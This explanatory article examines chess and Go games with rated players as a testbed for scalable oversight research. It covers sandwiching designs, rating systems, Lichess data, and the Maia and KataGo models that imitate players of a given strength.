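# Rated human players in chess and Go as a testbed for supervising stronger systems

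## What do games with rated players offer research on supervision?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Chess and Go are convenient testbeds for this research because programs play both games far better than any person, many people play them, and almost every regular player has a number or grade that measures their strength. A researcher can choose a weak party and a strong party whose difference in strength is roughly known, let one supervise, copy or advise the other, and check the outcome against a program stronger than both.

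Developers often steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Training on such a reviewer's ratings would pass the reviewer's mistakes on to the model.

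Supervision of stronger systems is hard to study before those systems exist. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, noted that current systems did not yet broadly exceed human abilities, so techniques meant for stronger systems were often unnecessary and clumsy when applied to them. That difficulty shrinks as models improve, but researchers still can't tell whether supervision succeeded if nobody can judge the work. An experiment therefore needs someone or something stronger than the supervised system to assess the result.

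### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which a model already outdoes one group of people but not another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. They then look for a method by which the less capable group can get the model to do what the more capable group would have got it to do. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program supervise a coding model, and the target is the performance that expert engineers got from the same model.

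Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model, without help from experts or their writings, until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then examine the model and compare it with one that they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique and repeat the experiment. They hope to end up with a technique that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

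The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who lack the expertise to check a program direct a strong model, and an expert only evaluates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether an argument between two sides helps a weaker judge give a stronger model better training labels.

The first trial by Bowman and colleagues shows that it can be hard to ensure that supervisors are weaker than the system they supervise. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two sets, one of specialised exam questions and one about long stories that they had only five minutes to consult. They had help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. But each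 group of five included one person whose unaided score was far above those of the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also above the assistant's. The researchers could identify these two people only by testing everyone first, and they left both out of the results because a supervisor who outperforms the assistant is not a weak supervisor.

Chess ratings already sort players by strength, so researchers can make the gap between the supervisor and the supervised system as wide or as narrow as they like. For example, a player rated 1100 can supervise a model of master strength, with Stockfish, a free engine that plays far above human level, as the referee. Because the referee is an engine, the supervised system can also be stronger than every human, an advantage that matters more for the long-run problem. Cotra's design doesn't allow this, because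 human experts form the top layer and the model has to stay below them.

### Chess as a model system

The best-known case for using chess this way predates Cotra's proposal and started from a different concern. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, were interested in fields where people will go on working alongside programs that surpass them. They proposed chess as a "model system", a simple case that researchers study closely for what it may teach about harder ones, much as geneticists study fruit flies. They set three requirements:

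- AI must already be superhuman at the task, so that its own limits do not prevent it from matching any level of human skill.
- There must be a large number of recorded human decisions, each with its full context.
- The decisions must come from people of widely different ability.

Chess meets all of these requirements. By 2005, engines were clearly stronger than the best humans. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the sites stored each position, each move and how long the player took to make it. The players ranged from beginners to the world champion.

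A system can match people's overall accuracy and still make mistakes on entirely different cases. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened chess engines by limiting how far ahead they could look, and found that even the weakened versions predicted the moves of stronger players better than those of weaker ones. A weakened engine is therefore a poor substitute for a weak player. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own experiments, which use small language models in place of human supervisors, because a small model's errors may not resemble the errors that people will make. Game archives contain actual human errors, sorted by the strength of the player.

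Cotra, however, preferred "fuzzy" tasks such as giving health advice, which have no exact training signal that a computer can generate by itself. In Go, winning and losing provide that signal, and enough training on it brings out everything a program is capable of. AlphaGo Zero resembles the situation of interest because it makes moves that top players probably could not even recognise as good, but it learned by playing against itself and needed no human judge.

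This objection is right about how to train a Go program, but it has less force against an experiment that hides the true answers from the learner and uses them only for scoring, as Burns and colleagues do with correct labels when they test a weakly supervised model. Even with the answers hidden, the task is not fuzzy. A weak chess supervisor can be badly wrong about which move wins but still knows what counts as winning, whereas a person judging health advice or a research plan may be unsure both which option is best and what would make it best.

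### Ratings and ranks

A rating is a number, estimated from game results, that predicts how two players in the same pool will score against each other. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised and the international chess federation FIDE adopted, converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, give the standard formula:

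E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R) / 400))

R is the player's rating and R_opp the opponent's. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.316, and the expected score E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. At 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Because a draw counts as half a point, the expected score can be higher than the chance of winning. A score of 76 from 100 games might mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

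After the game, the rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets the step size. An upset therefore changes ratings more than an expected result does. If K is 20, the 200-point favourite gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss.

Elo does not measure how uncertain a rating is. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) points out that it makes no distinction between a rating based on three games and one based on three thousand. Glicko-2, which Mark Glickman developed and the chess site Lichess uses, adds two quantities for each player. The rating deviation measures the uncertainty of the estimate, and the volatility measures how consistently the player performs. A newcomer starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350, so a 95% interval of two deviations either way runs from 800 to 2200. The interval narrows as the player's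 results come in. Experiments that sort people by skill can use the deviation to judge which supervisors' ratings are reliable.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in a pool would not change its predictions. A rating of 1500 is therefore meaningful only relative to the players whose results produced it. Even within Lichess, each player has a separate rating for each speed of play, from half a minute per player for the whole game to more than a quarter of an hour. A 1500 at one speed is not equivalent to a 1500 at another, and neither converts directly into a FIDE rating or a rating on a different site.

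Research papers add their own rating pools. Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on chess-playing language models and found that only five estimated a rating, and that no two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. Several of the five based their ratings on Stockfish's adjustable skill levels. Level 0 corresponds to about 1320 Elo and level 5 to about 2204, but these figures vary with the hardware, the version of the program and the time allowed. A model rated 1700 in one paper may well be weaker than a model rated 1500 in another.

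Go players traditionally use ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then move to 1 dan and count up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. Among amateurs, the gap in ranks sets the handicap. Each rank is worth roughly one extra stone at the start, so a 5 kyu playing a 2 kyu would receive about three. A rank gap therefore gives the handicap that should make a game even, while a rating gap predicts the score of a game without a handicap. Go servers usually calculate a hidden rating and display it as a rank, and a 3 dan on one server may be a 1 dan on another. Models can take ranks as input, just as they can take ratings. *Matilda* (2026), for instance, models human play with a Go network that was trained on human games and takes the player's rank as an input.

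### The records and the referee

Most of the chess research draws on Lichess, which publishes every rated game played on its site. By June 2026 it had released 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess, about 2.5 terabytes compressed. Each record gives the moves, the result and both players' ratings. Records since April 2017 also give the time left on the clock after every move, so researchers can exclude moves that players made when short of time. Lichess also publishes about six million puzzles, and it rates them by treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle. This puts the difficulty of a task and the skill of a person on the same kind of scale, which few other fields can do.

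Go has no public archive of comparable size. Researchers use games from servers such as KGS and OGS, where most players are amateurs, and collections of professional games such as GoGoD. The ranks in these sources follow different conventions, so combining them takes more care than adding another month of Lichess games. This is one reason chess supplies much more of the evidence than Go.

To grade a move, an engine evaluates the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Zhou and colleagues define the centipawn loss of a move as the evaluation after the engine's best move minus the evaluation after the move the player made. The trouble with centipawns is that the same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Lichess converts them into a winning chance with a formula that Frisoni and colleagues reproduce:

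Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Giving up 100 centipawns lowers a player's winning chance from 50% to about 41% in a level position, but only from 95% to 93% when the player is 800 centipawns ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg converted evaluations to winning chances differently, by counting how often Lichess players won from positions with each evaluation. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the winning chance by at least 10 percentage points. Their scale describes how games between people turn out rather than perfect play.

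About 6% of the Lichess games include Stockfish evaluations. These are mostly games that someone asked to have analyzed, so they are not a random sample. A researcher who wants evaluations for the rest has to run the engine.

Stockfish, the engine that grades the moves, is very good but not perfect. Lichess illustrates its evaluation files with sample positions, one of which is evaluated at several search depths, depth being roughly the number of single moves the engine looks ahead. At depth 31, Stockfish's first choice was a pawn push, with White 1.90 pawns ahead. At depth 36, it was a bishop move, with White 3.11 ahead. By the Lichess formula, the deeper search raised White's winning chances from 67% to 76%, a change nearly the size of a blunder. Errors of this size hardly matter when the engine grades a player rated 1200, whose mistakes are larger and far more frequent, but they matter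 more when the player is almost as strong as the engine.

### Policy, value, search and cloning in one position

Lichess also gives a sample game to show the format of its records. White, rated 2100, has 18 seconds left before the eleventh move. Stockfish evaluates the position at −0.12, slightly worse than equal for White. White then develops a knight to d2, and the evaluation drops to −3.15. White's winning chance falls from 49% to 24%, which makes the move a blunder by any of these measures.

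A player's or model's *policy* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. In this position, a hurried human might give the knight move a substantial probability, since bringing out an undeveloped piece is normally sensible, while a strong engine would give it almost none.

The *value* of the position is the expected result of the game, which depends on who plays the remaining moves and how. White could expect close to half a point if engines played both sides, but less with this player and the time left on the clock. White ran out of time three moves later.

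*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. A chess program might consider a knight move, Black's replies and White's answers to those, then use the values of the final positions to evaluate the knight move. By searching, a program can discover a flaw in a natural-looking move that it would need to have learned already if it played straight from its policy.

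*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to copy recorded human choices. In this position the human played the knight move, so training rewards the model for predicting it. Training on Stockfish's choices would reward a different move. The cloned model's moves alone are not enough to show whether it can also learn which move Stockfish would choose.

### Three ways to use the data

Researchers can use games with rated players to model the weaker party in supervision. They can't ask thousands of players rated 1100 to comment on millions of positions, but a model that predicts those players' moves can stand in for them. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced, predicts moves using separate networks trained on human games from different rating bands.

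Researchers can also have the weaker party train the stronger. A capable model learns from flawed labels or from weak players' games, and researchers use the referee to measure how far it surpasses its teachers. Burns and colleagues, whose tests included chess puzzles, measure the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, then report the share of that gap that the weakly supervised model closes.

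The last is to let the two work together, with the engine as adviser, partner or teacher. Strength alone does not make an engine good at these roles. CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, observes that engines recommend the moves they would play, which are not always the moves an average player should choose. The best move on the board may lead to a position that only the engine can handle.

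## How is a model trained to predict the move of a player with a given rating?

In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether a strong chess engine can imitate weak players if it is weakened, as chess sites do to give beginners an opponent they can beat. The weakened engines still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The test used 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, and players rated from 1100 to 1900. It measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from human games in which a model's top prediction is the move the human played.

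The Stockfish versions matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, and the players' rating made little difference. At depth 15, Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1900 only 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. Depth 1 matched human moves more often than depth 5 did, and depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy although they differ considerably in strength. The version that best predicted players rated 1100 was far stronger than they were.

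Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that learned chess by playing against itself, so researchers can weaken it by using a copy saved early in its training. The best copy matched 46% of human moves. A copy of intermediate strength matched 40%, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

These figures are old, and engines have become much stronger since, but more strength would not have helped them predict human moves. An engine with a short search still plays the best move it can find, and it makes mistakes when the refutation lies just beyond its search. A person rated 1100 makes mistakes for other reasons, such as pursuing an attack and forgetting an undefended piece.

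### Maia: nine networks for nine rating bands

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by behavioural cloning. They trained the type of neural network that the chess engine Leela uses to predict the moves in human games. They sorted Lichess games into nine 100-point rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same band. They then trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. To predict the move of a player rated 1340, a researcher runs the network for the 1300–1399 band and takes its most probable move.

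Maia does not search. Adding a short search of ten simulated continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This may be because people often play a move when they have missed its flaw, and a search that finds the flaw makes the model less likely to predict that move.

Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its own rating band, usually one band higher. The 1100 network's highest accuracy was 50.8%, for players rated in the 1200s, and the 1900 network's was 52.9%, for players in its own band. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of players rated 1100, which was as high as the best engine's accuracy for any group of players.

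Even when players made a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted the exact move about a quarter of the time. It was not obvious beforehand that mistakes could be predicted. Maia Chess points out in *Introducing Maia* (2020) that weak players might simply have played good moves mixed with random blunders, which no model could have predicted, and stronger players the same with fewer blunders. In one of the project's examples, White can push a pawn to attack the queen, which is tempting but throws away most of a large advantage, or capture with a pawn, which opens the position decisively. The networks for ratings from 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which the human played, and those for 1500 and above predict the capture.

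Weaker players therefore share recognisable wrong ideas, at least in part, and tend to drop them as they improve. This is useful for experiments on supervision because collecting enough labels from a weak supervisor would largely cancel out random errors but not shared wrong ideas.

### Maia-2: one network that takes ratings as input

Using nine separate networks has several drawbacks. Each network learns only from games in its own rating band and is not given the opponent's rating. Neighbouring networks can also disagree erratically, in a way that seldom matches how real players improve. For example, the 1100 and 1500 networks may find the right move in a position where the 1300 network blunders.

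*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that receives both players' ratings along with the position. This method, called skill conditioning, lets researchers use the same network to predict the moves of players at different levels by changing the rating they feed in.

1. The network looks up a vector, a list of 128 numbers, for the rating band of the player to move and another for the opponent's band. The bands are 100 points wide, with an open-ended one at each end. Nobody chooses the numbers; training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.
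2. A convolutional network, which scans the board with small filters, turns the position into eight maps of the board. Each map records some learned feature of the position.
3. Attention layers combine the maps, using the rating vectors to decide how much weight each map receives.
4. Output layers turn the combined maps into a probability for each move and a prediction of the result.

The third step is where the rating takes effect. Attention is the central operation of transformers, the type of network behind language models. For each part of the input, the network computes a query vector and a key vector, and a part draws most on those parts whose keys best match its query. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

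Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

Here Q is the query computed from the board, e_a and e_o are the rating vectors of the active player and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W* is a learned matrix that converts the result to the right size. Changing a rating changes the queries, which changes the weights on the maps and therefore the move probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed these attention layers and sent the rating vectors straight to the output layers, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

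On the test games from the original Maia work, Maia-2 averaged 53.3% accuracy across three strength groups, against 51.4% for the best single Maia network. A version of Maia-2 trained on the same source games as Maia scored 52.7%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the design accounts for 73% of the gain and the additional data for the rest. That split slightly overstates the attention mechanism's contribution, because a unified network can also learn from games between unequal players, which the nine Maia networks had to discard.

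The opponent's rating affected the predicted move much less than the player's own. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%.

The larger improvement was in coherence, meaning that predictions change gradually with rating, as players' skill does. Tang and colleagues call predictions for a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step up in rating. Predictions were monotonic in about 1% of positions for the nine Maia networks and 27% for Maia-2. In a checkmate puzzle rated 1500, for example, Maia-2's probability for the winning move rose steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move became its top prediction at 1500. Among the older networks, the one for 1100-rated players solved the puzzle, but the one for 1700-rated players failed.

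The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere disqualifies a position. Tang and colleagues also chose not to force the network's predictions to be monotonic, because some real differences between levels may not be. Still, 27% of positions pass, so most have at least one reversal. An experimenter who raises a simulated supervisor's rating by 100 points can be fairly confident that it improves on average, but not that it improves in any particular position.

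### Maia-3: squares as tokens and a sliding rating

Maia-3, released in May 2026 and described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is a transformer throughout. A transformer divides its input into units called tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. In the Chessformer architecture, each of the board's 64 squares is a token.

Twelve numbers describe each square of the board, one for each type of piece in each colour. The number for the piece on the square is 1 and the others are 0, so an empty square has twelve zeros. The model receives these numbers for the current position and the seven before it, or 96 per square. It then appends a vector of 128 numbers for each player's rating, so each square enters the network as a list of 352 numbers.

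The network also needs information about how squares relate to each other. Most transformers represent this by distance, which suits text but not chess, where a bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move. Chessformer summarises the whole board and uses the summary to compute an extra term for every pair of squares, which it adds to the attention scores. Monroe and colleagues call this Geometric Attention Bias. In their example, the ordinary attention scores from a white rook's square pick out important pieces, the extra term picks out squares a rook's move away, and the sum picks out a pinned black knight that the rook attacks. In their small model, the method gave 55.4% accuracy, against 54.7% and 54.6% for two simpler ways of encoding position.

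To predict a move, the network scores every pair of starting and destination squares, which together form a 64-by-64 grid, with additional scores for the piece a promoted pawn becomes.

For ratings, Maia-3 gives up Maia-2's bands. It learns only two rating vectors, a weak one assigned to a rating of 0 and a strong one assigned to 5000, and mixes them in proportion to the player's rating k:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

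For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000, or 0.7, so the input is 70% of the weak vector plus 30% of the strong one. For a player rated 2500, the input is half of each. Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000, so the network is trained only on mixtures with γ between about 0.4 and 0.9. A rating of 4000 is outside that range, and there is no reason to expect engine-level play from the network at that setting.

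Maia-2 and Maia-3 represent skill differently. Maia-2 groups ratings into bands and gives each band its own vector, because behaviour does not change in proportion to rating and a separate vector can capture whatever is peculiar to its band. As a result, Maia-2 cannot distinguish a player rated 1510 from one rated 1590, or between any two players above 2000. Maia-3 can. Its mixture places ratings on a straight line only at the input, and later layers can respond to that line in any way the data support. Maia-3 also differs from Maia-2 in so many other respects that its better results do not show which encoding is better.

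Monroe and colleagues trained the same architecture on games that Leela had played against itself. Using the resulting network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. The same architecture can therefore be used to imitate a player rated 800 or to beat Stockfish, depending on whose moves it learns to predict.

### Training data and training targets

All three projects discarded many positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the first ten ply of each game (a ply is one move by one player) because people often play openings from memory. They also left out the fastest games and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when people may play almost at random. Tang and colleagues followed the same rules. Monroe and colleagues also dropped the time-pressure moves, but they kept openings in the training data and left them out only when testing.

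Maia was trained on games of different speeds, although Lichess rates each speed separately. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 only on rapid games, since a rapid rating of 1800 indicates a significantly weaker player than a blitz rating of 1800. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 only on blitz games, which are faster. A rating setting of 1500 therefore refers to different players in Maia-2 and Maia-3.

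Most games on Lichess are between players of middling strength, so a network trained on all of them would mostly learn to predict those players. To balance the ratings, Monroe and colleagues split the archive into chunks of 20,000 games, sorted each chunk into 22 rating bands and took at most ten games from each band. Tang and colleagues balanced pairs of ratings, so that games between unequal players, which are rare, make up a larger share of the training data than of the archive. They kept 169 million of 5.14 billion games, about 3%.

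The networks learn to predict both the move and the result of the game. Training reduces the sum of the errors on these predictions. In Maia-3, the error on the result has a tenth of the weight of the error on the move. Maia-2 also has a third task, predicting other facts about the position and the move, including which moves are legal, which piece the human moved and whether the move gave check. Removing this task lowered its accuracy by about 0.6 points.

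The predicted result is the value of the position when people with the given ratings play the remaining moves. This forecast may differ from what the player believes. For example, someone rated 1200 may feel sure of winning a position that such players usually lose. Researchers who need the weak player's own opinion of a position, and not just their choice of move, cannot take it directly from this output.

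### How accurate are they?

The three generations meet on a test that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, made for Allie, a model that represents a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model represents a text. The test has 884,049 positions from blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, with roughly equal numbers of games from each band of 100 rating points. Zhang and colleagues removed time-pressure moves and the first five moves of each game. (Monroe and colleagues describe the same set as missing the first ten moves, presumably because they count each player's move separately.)

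| Model | Parameters | Uses earlier positions | Searches | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | no | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | yes | no | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | yes | no | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | no | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | yes | no | 53.7% |
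| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | no | 52.0% |
| Maia, nearest of nine networks | 92 million in total | unclear | no | 51.6% |

The margin of error is about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the order. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model not built for chess, predicted moves by continuing the written record of the game and still beat two specialised models.

GPT-3.5 had an advantage over Maia-2 because it was given the written record of the whole game, while Maia-2 was given only the current position. In theory, the best move depends only on the current position, apart from a few details such as castling rights and repetitions. Tang and colleagues therefore left out the earlier moves, whose effect on human choices they judged to be small. This reduced the computation needed for training and allows the model to work on puzzles and other positions that have no game behind them.

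Monroe and colleagues found that their small model predicted 54.0% of moves correctly when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the seven before it. Giving it 31 earlier positions brought no further gain. People follow plans, and their last few moves often show what those plans are. The gain was largest at low ratings. The researchers think this is because recent moves give information about the particular player, whose choices are otherwise harder to guess.

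Some of the gap between Maia-2 and Maia-3 comes from the history in Maia-3's input rather than from better design. History doesn't explain the whole gap, because the small Maia-3 model without it still beat Maia-2 by two points with about a fifth of the parameters. Maia-2 was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on rapid games but tested on blitz games with blitz ratings.

The original Maia's score is harder to interpret. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave their networks the previous 12 ply and found that this added about 3 points, but Monroe and colleagues list Maia as using no earlier positions. If Zhang and colleagues ran it without them, 51.6% understates its ability. The test also includes many players above 2000, for whom the nearest Maia network is the one for 1900.

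### Why 100% is out of reach

Suppose that 60% of players rated 1500 would choose move A in some position, 30% would choose B and 10% would choose C. The best prediction is A, but it will be wrong 40% of the time, even if the model has estimated these proportions exactly. The highest accuracy any model can reach is therefore the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. Maia Chess notes that even the same person might choose a different move the second time they see a position.

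Most positions in the archive occur only once, so nobody can count what other players would have done and calculate this ceiling directly. Indirect evidence suggests that current models are close to it for weaker players. The large Maia-3 model has more than three times as many parameters as the medium one, but its accuracy is only half a percentage point higher. Monroe and colleagues report that accuracy appears to level off at around 50% for low and intermediate ratings, and that larger models help mainly with strong players.

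However, the ceiling on accuracy depends on the model's inputs. Adding earlier positions raised accuracy most for weaker players, so some of what had looked random was predictable. Adding the players' identities, or how long they had thought about earlier moves, might make more of the remainder predictable.

Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Leela matches more than 40% of human moves even though it isn't designed to imitate people, because many positions have one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece. Improving on that level is harder, and although the maximum possible accuracy is unknown, a gain of a few percentage points in this range is substantial.

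Accuracy ignores everything except the top prediction. Perplexity takes account of the probability that the model gave to the move actually played, whether or not it was the top one. If p₁ to p_N are those probabilities in N positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gave the human's move a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four moves. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 to the moves played in three positions has a perplexity of 5.8. If the last probability rises to 0.1, perplexity falls to 3.4, but accuracy doesn't change if the third move is still not the top prediction. A perfect model has a perplexity above 1 for the same reason that its accuracy is below 100%. In the position with the 60–30–10 split, the lowest possible perplexity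 is about 2.5.

Maia-2 lowered average perplexity to 4.07, from 4.67 for the best of the older networks. The older networks seem less well matched to their target ratings by perplexity than by accuracy, since Maia 1900 had a lower perplexity than Maia 1100 even on players rated below 1600. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) used a much cruder method, training a separate model for each of seven rating groups to predict the next move from the previous four. These models have no representation of the board and can propose illegal moves, but perplexity still tended to be lowest, as expected, when a model was tested on games from its own group.

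For an experiment that needs a simulated weak player, the probabilities matter more than the top prediction. A simulation that always plays A in the 60–30–10 position never makes the choices that 40% of real players make. If B is a blunder, the simulated player is too strong. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities avoids this if the probabilities are right.

### Go: conditioning on rank and era

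KataGo, a free Go engine that plays at superhuman strength, has had a human-imitation network since July 2024. Its developers trained the network on many human games to predict the moves of players at every rank and the results of the games. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer's announcement on a Go forum, Crazy Stone and Zen used human-imitation networks before AlphaGo and reached low to middle dan ranks without search. Those programs needed different networks or bots for different levels, while KataGo's single network can switch between ranks.

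Users choose a profile, from 20 kyu to 9 dan, for the player they want to imitate. They can give Black and White different ranks, so that the network predicts how each would play against a stronger or weaker opponent. According to the documentation, predictions may become unreliable when the gap exceeds nine ranks, because the training data contain few such games. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows the predictions for one position at three ranks. For 20 kyu players, the network predicts that Black will respond to White's last move by placing a stone next to it. For 1 dan players, it predicts one of the standard moves against that local shape. For 9 dan players, its top prediction is an attack on a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves on the board.

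KataGo's predictions are conditioned on era as well as rank, while the chess models have no such condition. Each rank comes in a modern version and in a version with the opening style of 2016, before players began to copy AI programs. Another set of profiles imitates professionals and advanced trainees from any year between 1800 and 2023. According to the developer's announcement, predictions for professionals change sharply between 2017 and 2018 for the 3-3 invasion, an early move deep into the opponent's corner. Two players of the same rank can thus have quite different policies because they learned the game at different times. Maia-2, by contrast, learned from almost eleven years of chess games without any information about their dates.

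KataGo's documentation recommends imitating a player with the approach described above for chess, which is to skip the search and choose moves at random in proportion to the network's probabilities. It also advises leaving the move history enabled, since people respond to recent moves. Even a few steps of search make the imitation too strong, because they solve tactical problems that a player of the target rank would miss.

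The documentation lists several flaws that come from the game records. Some players' recorded ranks are wrong, some players lose on purpose to keep a low rank, and some secretly use engines. People also resign or play recklessly after a setback, which distorts the predicted results. Predictions for handicap games are also biased, because White is usually the stronger player and some servers give Black too few stones. At weaker ranks, the network may pass too early and leave the game unfinished.

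There is little evidence on how well the network matches each rank. The release notes show screenshots of its predictions but give no accuracy figures. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, one beginner who estimated their own level at 18 to 20 kyu reported regularly beating the network at settings as strong as 10 kyu, but wondered whether they had set it up wrongly. A network can predict single moves well and still play whole games at the wrong strength, so it would be worth testing this one against real 10 kyu players before using it as a 10 kyu supervisor.

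The developers expect the network to play worse than the top-ranked players it imitates. They compare its output to a strong player's first instinct before reading ahead, and from middle to high dan it may need some search to match players at those ranks.

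## Why are top players and individual players harder to predict?

Strong players agree more often about the best move, which makes them easier to predict up to a point. *Matilda*, which tested the medium-sized Maia-3 network on recent Lichess games, reports that it predicted 57.1% of moves by players rated 1000 to 2500 and 62.9% by those between 2700 and 2800. Accuracy then falls to 60.8% for players in the 2800s and 59.8% for those in the 2900s. Better predictions are possible at this level, since a model that also uses engine analysis predicted 68% of moves by players above 3000, while Maia-3 predicted 61%.

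Strong players choose many moves by habit, but they may also reject a natural move after calculating that it loses a piece four moves later. Maia-3 does not search, so it will still predict the natural move.

The shortfall is larger in playing strength than in accuracy, because one missed tactic can lose an otherwise well-played game. Jacob, Wu and colleagues noted in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that the Maia network for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below that level.

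### Search that stays close to human play

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left search out of Maia because it made the predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues found that search improves predictions if it stays close enough to the moves people play.

They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time and keeps a running estimate of how well each move turns out. At every position s along the line, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

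Q(s,a) + c × τ(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the estimated result of playing the move, and τ(s,a) is the probability that the imitation network assigns to it. N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any move in the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried this move. The second term steers the search towards moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search repeats a move. The constant c sets the weight of the human policy.

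When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new policy, π. Earlier work by Grill and colleagues had shown that this policy approximately maximises

Σₐ π(s,a) Q(s,a) − λ D_KL(τ ‖ π)

The first part is the expected result of playing according to π. The second penalizes departures from the human policy τ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves of τ ln(τ/π). It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes very large when π gives almost no probability to a move that people often play. The weight λ grows with c.

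Suppose people play move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, and the search finds B better, with an expected score of 0.6 against 0.4. The policy that maximises the formula plays B 45% of the time if λ is 1, 63% if λ is 0.2, and 97% if λ is 0.01, which is close to what an ordinary engine would do.

Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 lines per position to three Maia networks and to a Go network trained on professional games. The table gives move-matching accuracy.

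| Network | Players predicted | No search | Best value of c | Lowest value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network | professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

In chess, the gain from search grew with the players' rating, and the best value of c fell. Both trends fit the idea that stronger players calculate more. Search often improved accuracy and strength together, and some versions with search beat the plain network in more than 90% of games while also predicting people better. Jacob and colleagues did not play these versions against people, so they could not check whether the 1900 network with search was as strong as a player rated 1900.

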